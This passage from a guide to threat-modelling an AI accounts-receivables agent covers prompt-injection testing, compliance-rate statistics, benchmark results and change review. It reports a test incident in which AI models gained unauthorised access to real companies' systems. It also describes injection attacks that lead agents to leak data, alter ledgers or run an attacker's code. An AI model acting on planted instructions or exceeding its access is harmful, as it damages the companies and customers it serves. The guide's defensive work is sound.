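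If the marker doesn't arrive, either the model didn't follow the instruction or the software blocked the email. Only a block shows that the path is closed, so the team has to test the block without relying on the model. A tester can send a tool call straight to the agent's software, as if a fooled model had requested it. An email to an outside address should become a draft. A call to the fetch tool should fail because the tool has been removed. A chat reply containing an image address should appear as plain text and trigger no request in every program that displays replies. These checks cover all 27 disclosure paths, because each one ended at one of these three channels.

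The two paths to the ledger are still open, so the team needs to know how often the model complies and how often a clerk stops the change. To measure compliance, the team plants a request for a later due date in the invented customer's record, gives the assistant ordinary tasks, and counts how often it proposes the change. A handful of tries proves little, because a model that complies 13% of the time would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of not complying in any of 20 independent tries. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 tries without the model complying once.

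The wording has to vary too, since 300 copies of one email would show only that this email fails. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one.

To measure how often clerks stop bad ledger changes, the company can plant 20 false changes among roughly 1,000 genuine ones over 100 working days. The software discards each false change even if a clerk approves it. Approval is worthwhile if clerks stop at least 27% of bad changes. If they stop 12 of the 20, the 95% range for their true rate is 36% to 81%, which is entirely above that threshold. If they stop eight, the range is 19% to 64%, so the company still can't tell whether approval is worthwhile. Planting false changes more often would give a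 quicker answer, but it would probably overstate the clerks' normal rate, because clerks who see a bad request every day stay alert.

### Finding paths the map missed

Path tests cover only the paths on the list. To find others, the team compares the map with records of what the assistant has done:

```
for each tool call in the log:
    is the tool on the map, with this identity and this destination?
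for each outgoing network connection:
    does a logged tool call or a displayed reply explain it?
for each arrow on the map:
    does it ever appear in the logs?
```

A "no" to either of the first two questions means the map or the configuration is wrong. A "no" to the third may mean that the connection is unused, in which case the company can remove it, or that its traffic isn't logged. The team can find out which by sending a marker through the connection and searching the logs for it.

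Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the open internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

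Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other case as serious. This scan looked for traces of actual connections, while the first had relied on people's beliefs about which tests could reach the internet. A team checking its own map should likewise start with network traffic rather than the tools it already knows about. This check will still miss anything that leaves from a vendor's servers, as the ReLeak attacks did, unless the vendor shares its logs.

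### How often current models comply

Published tests give a team some idea of what to expect, but the figures vary enormously. For Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, they range from less than 0.1% to more than half:

| Setting | Attacker | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Successful attempts, extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and screen control | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks, written against other models | 0.1% | Not reported |
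| Screen control | Adapts; 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% (2 scenarios) | 0.07% (2 scenarios) |
| Web browsing | Attacks developed on an older model; 10 tries at each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% (10 scenarios) | 0% |
| Coding | Adapts; 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% (31 scenarios) | 2.05% (18 scenarios) |
| Coding | A stronger version of the same attacker | 56.87% (38 scenarios) | 12.80% (36 scenarios) |

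The extra safeguards are probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second program also checked the model's actions.

The fixed attacks in the first row come from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security-testing company that built the benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and model developers. They allow comparison between developers. With 15 tries, an attacker succeeds 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others fall between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 matches or beats its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test.

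OpenAI tests its models with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them. However, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports results that imply a 2.87% attack success rate against GPT-6 Sol. Going by this test, a company that switched from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol would face nearly 14 times as many successful attacks.

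No developer has reduced successful attacks to zero against every attacker. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor believes no other benchmark has done this.

These rates are far lower than those of early 2025. In January of that year, NIST's US AI Safety Institute tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and new attacks written for that model worked 81% of the time. That October, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), discussed earlier, reported that adaptive attacks beat most of 12 defences. Adaptive attacks still succeed much more often than a fixed list of attacks.

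### Why repeated attempts matter

A low success rate protects less than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% |

An email costs almost nothing to send, so most attackers can easily afford 100 tries. An attacker with no particular target can also try 1,000 companies once each. At 0.21%, about two of the 1,000 agents would comply.

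In practice, the attempts are not independent. With the probes on, 2.05% of the first coding attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke only 18, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it controlled a screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would make at least one success in 200 independent attempts almost certain, but the actual rate was 78.6%.

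An average rate can therefore overstate the risk on some paths and greatly understate it on others. This is a good reason to measure compliance separately on each open path and to treat any successful attack as a weakness the attacker can use again.

### Why a benchmark rate does not transfer

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that percentages such as 0.21% measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real system. The chance that the model complies, which the expected-loss formula requires, could be higher or lower than 0.21% in a real system.

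A benchmark can be too reassuring because it contains only the attacks somebody thought of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the image channel in 2023, then built an ordinary-looking website and asked the agent to summarise it. The site led the agent through a series of reasonable-looking steps that ended with the agent running his code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. The attack worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

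A benchmark can also overstate the risk. Gray Swan trained both coding attackers on the same scenarios it then used to test the models, and gave the attackers 200 tries at each scenario. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The 56.87% figure is therefore better read as the result of a stress test than as a forecast.

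The model named in a benchmark may not be the one that answers. When Anthropic's filters flag a request as possibly about hacking or biology, they can pass it to an older model. In the first coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An agent that chases invoices should trigger the filters much less often than one that writes code, so it would have a different mix of models and a different attack success rate. The company can check its agent's mix if its logs record which model answered each request.

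Even a correct compliance rate covers only one step in the path. A receivables assistant that has been fooled still can't email a contract to a stranger, because the software saves the message as a draft. Published rates are useful for choosing between models, but the figures in the loss table should come from tests of the company's own agent.

### Changes that reopen the threat model

A threat model describes an agent on a particular day. Six kinds of change should make the team reopen it:

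| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool or MCP server | Rating sheet, acting identity, outbound channels and path search |
| A changed tool definition | Comparison with the approved copy, then the rating sheet |
| New data, or new people who can write to old data | Data labels and path search |
| Wider sharing of the agent, its data or its output | Permissions, outbound channels and path search |
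| Memory switched on | Data labels, path search, and tests that run over two sessions |
| A new model | Compliance tests on the open paths |

Suppose the platform's vendor switches on memory for the receivables assistant. The map gains a source that is both untrusted and sensitive. This adds no disclosure path, because all the outbound channels are still closed, but it does add a tampering path from memory to the ledger, raising the total from two to three.

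The small increase doesn't reflect a problem with the approval screen, which shows clerks where a new due date came from. If the screen now says "from memory", a clerk can't tell that the date came from a customer's email. The software has to store the original source with each memory entry and show that instead.

A month later, the sales department connects a tool that posts updates to a chat channel shared with customers:

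```
                       untrusted   sensitive   outbound   tampering   total
 after the cuts            2     x     3     x     0     +     2     =    2
 memory on                 3     x     4     x     0     +     3     =    3
 memory and channel        3     x     4     x     1     +     3     =   15
```

One new tool has added 12 paths. A planted email could now make the assistant post one customer's prices where other customers can read them.

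The two changes also create more paths together than they do separately. If two reviewers had each compared one change with the old map, the first would have found one new path due to memory and the second six due to the channel, bringing the total to nine. The real total is 15. The six missing paths all involve memory and end at the channel. In four, memory is the untrusted source, and in the other two it is only the sensitive source. A reviewer should therefore compare each change with a current map that includes other changes the company has approved but not yet made.

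The company can treat the new tool like external email, so that the assistant only drafts posts and a clerk publishes them. That closes the 12 disclosure paths and leaves three tampering paths. If the tool can also read the channel, customers' messages become a fourth untrusted source, which adds a fourth tampering path.

None of this helps if the team doesn't hear about the change. The sales department may see the new tool as a small convenience and not know that a threat model exists. The most reliable safeguard is a program that compares the agent's configuration with the parts list every night and blocks any tool that isn't listed. For hosted agents, the company may have to rely on the vendor's release notes and a regular review.

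New models are the most frequent change. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A new model adds no arrows to the map, so the team only has to repeat the compliance tests, which can run automatically. The team should keep everything else the same, so that any difference in the results must come from the model.

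Newer models aren't necessarily safer, so the team should still run these tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar setbacks.

### What official standards ask for

NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to US federal agencies, and many companies use it voluntarily. Several of its controls match parts of threat modelling for agents, although it was not written for them. These controls include an inventory of system components, limits on where information may flow, least privilege, analysis of each change in advance, and penetration testing.

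NIST is preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays still concern ordinary AI systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one proposed overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. Only the overlay for predictive AI has a published outline, dated January 2026.

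A vendor therefore can't yet show that its agent complies with NIST's agent overlay. For now, the Five Eyes guidance and Singapore's addendum are more useful to a reviewer because they deal with agents directly. The Five Eyes agencies' example of a procurement agent whose permissions the company reviewed only at launch shows the risk of never updating a threat model.

### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who didn't build the threat model can judge it by asking for evidence on these points:

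1. **Scope:** Does it state what must stay true, and which risks it leaves to others?
2. **Parts:** Do ten tool calls and ten network connections, picked at random from the logs, all appear on the map?
3. **Data:** Does each dataset have two labels, one for who can write to it and one for who would suffer from a leak? Does its trust label reflect its least trusted field?
4. **Tools:** Does each rating cover everything the tool's permissions allow, including arguments the model chooses?
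5. **Authority:** Does the map show whose permissions each call uses, and could an investigator trace a change back to the person who asked for it?
6. **Exits:** Does the list include images, links, previews, saved files and people?
7. **Paths:** Does a recount from the labels give the same number of disclosure and tampering paths?
8. **Scores:** Does each figure come with a range and a source, and do the scores allow for attackers who switch channels?
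9. **Closed paths:** Which setting closes each one, and when did someone last test it with the model out of the way?
10. **Open paths:** Who accepted the remaining risk, and how many tries and different wordings did the tests use?
11. **Changes:** Has anything on the reopening list happened since the date on the map?

The second and last points are the quickest to check and probably the most revealing. If a randomly chosen log entry is missing from the map, or the agent gained a tool after the team drew the map, the number of paths is wrong, and the team needs to recheck the scores and treatment plan that depend on it. For example, if a reviewer of the receivables assistant found a post to the customer channel in the logs, but the threat model still listed two paths, the reviewer could return the threat model without checking further.
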